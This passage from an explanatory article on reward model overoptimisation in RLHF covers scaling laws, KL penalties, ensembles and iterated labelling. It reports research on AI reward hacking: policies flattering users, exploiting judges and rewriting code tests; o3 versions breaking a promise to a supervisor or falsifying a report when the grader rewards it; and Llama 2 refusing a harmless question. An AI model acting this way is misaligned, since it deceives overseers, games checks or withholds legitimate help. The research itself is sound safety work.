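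Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so policies could move further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for both. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did to achieve a similar gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

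These experiments measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between the labels and what people want, which in practice adds to the problem. The gold model and the smaller ones also had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could make the results differ from those with human evaluators.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as a proxy for true quality. Penalising length during training, to correct a known bias towards longer answers, did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

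### What theory adds about the limits

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β), so an error in the score contributes a factor of exp(error/β). If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the odds of that answer relative to a correctly scored one are 2.7 times too high at β = 1, 7.4 times too high at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times too high at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact loss of true reward that results, and use it to explain why a weak penalty and an imperfect score together lead to severe overoptimisation.

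They also argue that the usual training on comparisons doesn't limit the size of the error, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. If every rater prefers A to B, the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, even if A is only slightly better. They suggest asking raters how strong their preferences are.

The number of comparisons sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true quality as a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence a developer allows, then in the simplest case

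gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. At best, the developer learns which of those is best, and the highest of n draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of log n. By this formula, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2M), moving further from the reference model can't raise the ceiling, so the distance a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

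Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each reward model, they found the largest true gain from choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The researchers didn't test the prediction with human raters or by training a policy.

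### Why a single score leaves room for exploitation

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a more general explanation. Its "proxy compression hypothesis" starts from the fact that people want many things from an answer, such as truth, safety and a suitable tone, while an evaluator reduces them all to one number. Very different answers can then get the same score, so a flawed evaluator may rate a fabricated argument as highly as a valid proof.

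Suppose a score adds points for accuracy and friendliness. An answer with 3 points for accuracy and 1 for friendliness scores the same as one with 1 for accuracy and 3 for friendliness. If the policy can become friendlier more easily than it can become more accurate, training will mostly make it friendlier. Wang and colleagues use the term amplification for the way optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score most easily. They add that repeatedly training the policy and the evaluator together can stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them.

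The survey applies this account to increasingly serious behaviour. A policy may lengthen its answers, flatter the user, invent reasoning for a guessed answer, exploit the known biases of an AI judge, or rewrite the tests meant to check its code.

Compression can't fully explain the errors. If people could rank every possible answer to a prompt, one number per answer would be enough to record the ranking, and a policy that maximised that number would write the answer they ranked highest. The errors arise because developers estimate the number from limited comparisons and because people disagree about the ranking. The hypothesis helps organise known failures, but it doesn't predict their size.

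*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO and an imperfect reward. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

### Why an accurate classifier can be a poor training target

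Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a rater prefers, then train the policy to maximise the reward model's scores. Lambert and Calandra call the difference between these two goals "objective mismatch".

In the example of invented quotations, only about one random pair of answers in 500 includes such a quotation, so the reward model would classify 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Yet the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers contains an invented quotation 63% of the time. This happens because rare answers have little effect on accuracy over random pairs, while optimisation selects the answers with the highest scores, however rare they are.

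Accuracy also ignores the size of an error. Scoring the wrong answer 0.1 points above the right one lowers a reward model's accuracy as much as scoring it 10 points above, but in reinforcement learning the second error has a far larger effect on the policy.

Real reward models are much less accurate than the one in the example. Lambert and Calandra report that these models usually reach at most 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons. They also criticise the common assumption that a policy is improving as long as its reward is rising. Developers often spend extra computation looking for settings that make the reward rise smoothly, which can worsen the mismatch between the reward and the policy's actual quality.

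The raters' comparisons can also differ from the model's eventual use. Lambert and Calandra give the example of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. The raters' preference for safe answers had apparently carried over to a harmless request that contained the word "kill".

Their paper argues a position and doesn't measure how often mismatch occurs. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-back comparisons are about equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Better classification therefore probably helps in general, even though Dou and colleagues' two reward models with similar accuracy trained policies of clearly different quality.

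### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

Everything described so far can happen to a model that contains no information about how its answers are scored. Training could also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and to act on that, even against the wishes of users or developers.

It is hard to test whether a model is following the grader or the developer, because both motives usually lead to the same behaviour. If the grader rewards honest answers and the developer wants them, a model that follows either will be honest. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the motives by changing what a model had learned about the grader and the developer.

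The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users preferred explicit loops. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The measure, called the grader gap, is

rate of compact lists when the grader favours them − rate when the grader favours loops

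A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. The documents never showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

The researchers used this elaborate design because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. Also, if the documents had described only the grader, the model might have inferred that users had the same preferences.

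They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader gap against all three grew during training. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents about authority.

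The most striking result concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

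The late version's honesty depended largely on what the grader was supposed to reward. The documents didn't make it less honest, since it had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate. The change in its behaviour came from documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also covers models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average grader gap on the list-building task from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

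The evidence of growth during training comes from only one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. The researchers had to revise the documents and training method many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the method had failed. They also tested the method on three models deliberately trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method identified the intended party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader.

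The study also isn't specific to learned evaluators. Its documents described automatic code graders, and a model could equally learn to follow what an exact checker rewards. A more accurate evaluator would reduce the conflict during training between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants, but it wouldn't determine how such a model behaves when no grader is present.

### Limiting the distance and stopping early

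The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, but its measured benefit is modest. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy's true quality depended only on its distance from the starting policy, whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, as stopping earlier would have done. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

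Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that a strong enough penalty could eliminate overoptimisation with a single reward model. The penalty had to be 20 times as strong as the small one that worked with their ensemble method, and the resulting policy was significantly worse than the best available.

KL divergence can also be a poor warning sign. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-back questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, while the reward rose and the KL divergence was still only about 0.007. A KL limit loose enough to allow useful learning in most other experiments would not have prevented the drop.

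Stopping early works only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. The reward model's score can't show this, because it keeps rising after that point. Someone has to compare answers from different stages of training, or run a check that wasn't used to compute the reward.

### Using several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes, so disagreement among them suggests that a high score may be wrong. Coste and colleagues trained five copies with different random starting points and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

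Suppose the five copies give one answer scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and all give another answer 1.8. The first answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.8, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.8 to 1. The second also ranks higher if we subtract half the variance from the average. The first answer's variance is 2.4, so its score falls to 0.8, while the second's stays at 1.8 because its scores don't vary.

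One study tested three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and penalising disagreement. It used a gold model with 7 billion weights and reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among raters. When choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With accurate labels, the improvement was about 30%. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without noticeably reducing quality.

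Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three scoring layers on one shared network and got a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models.

None of these combinations can detect a mistake that all the reward models share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the policy's true reward and the ideal in proportion to 1/√n, but only if the models' errors average out to zero. If raters consistently preferred invented quotations, every model would learn to overrate them, and adding more models would not correct the error.

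### Collecting fresh labels

New comparisons of the current policy's answers can correct a reward model's mistake that the policy has begun to exploit. Gao and colleagues' formula roughly predicts the benefit. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gain is b × d × log k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b × d, but from three to four adds only 0.29 × b × d. The prediction assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

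Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF, using a policy with 410 million weights and a gold model with 7 billion. Each round added labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. Overoptimisation generally decreased with each round, but for most methods the improvement slowed after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

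Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected to date worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its supervised version in every round was also reliable, though it discarded earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

Fresh labels can correct only the mistakes that raters notice. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so each round made the reward model more accurate. Human raters who prefer flattery or confident false claims would repeat that preference in every round.
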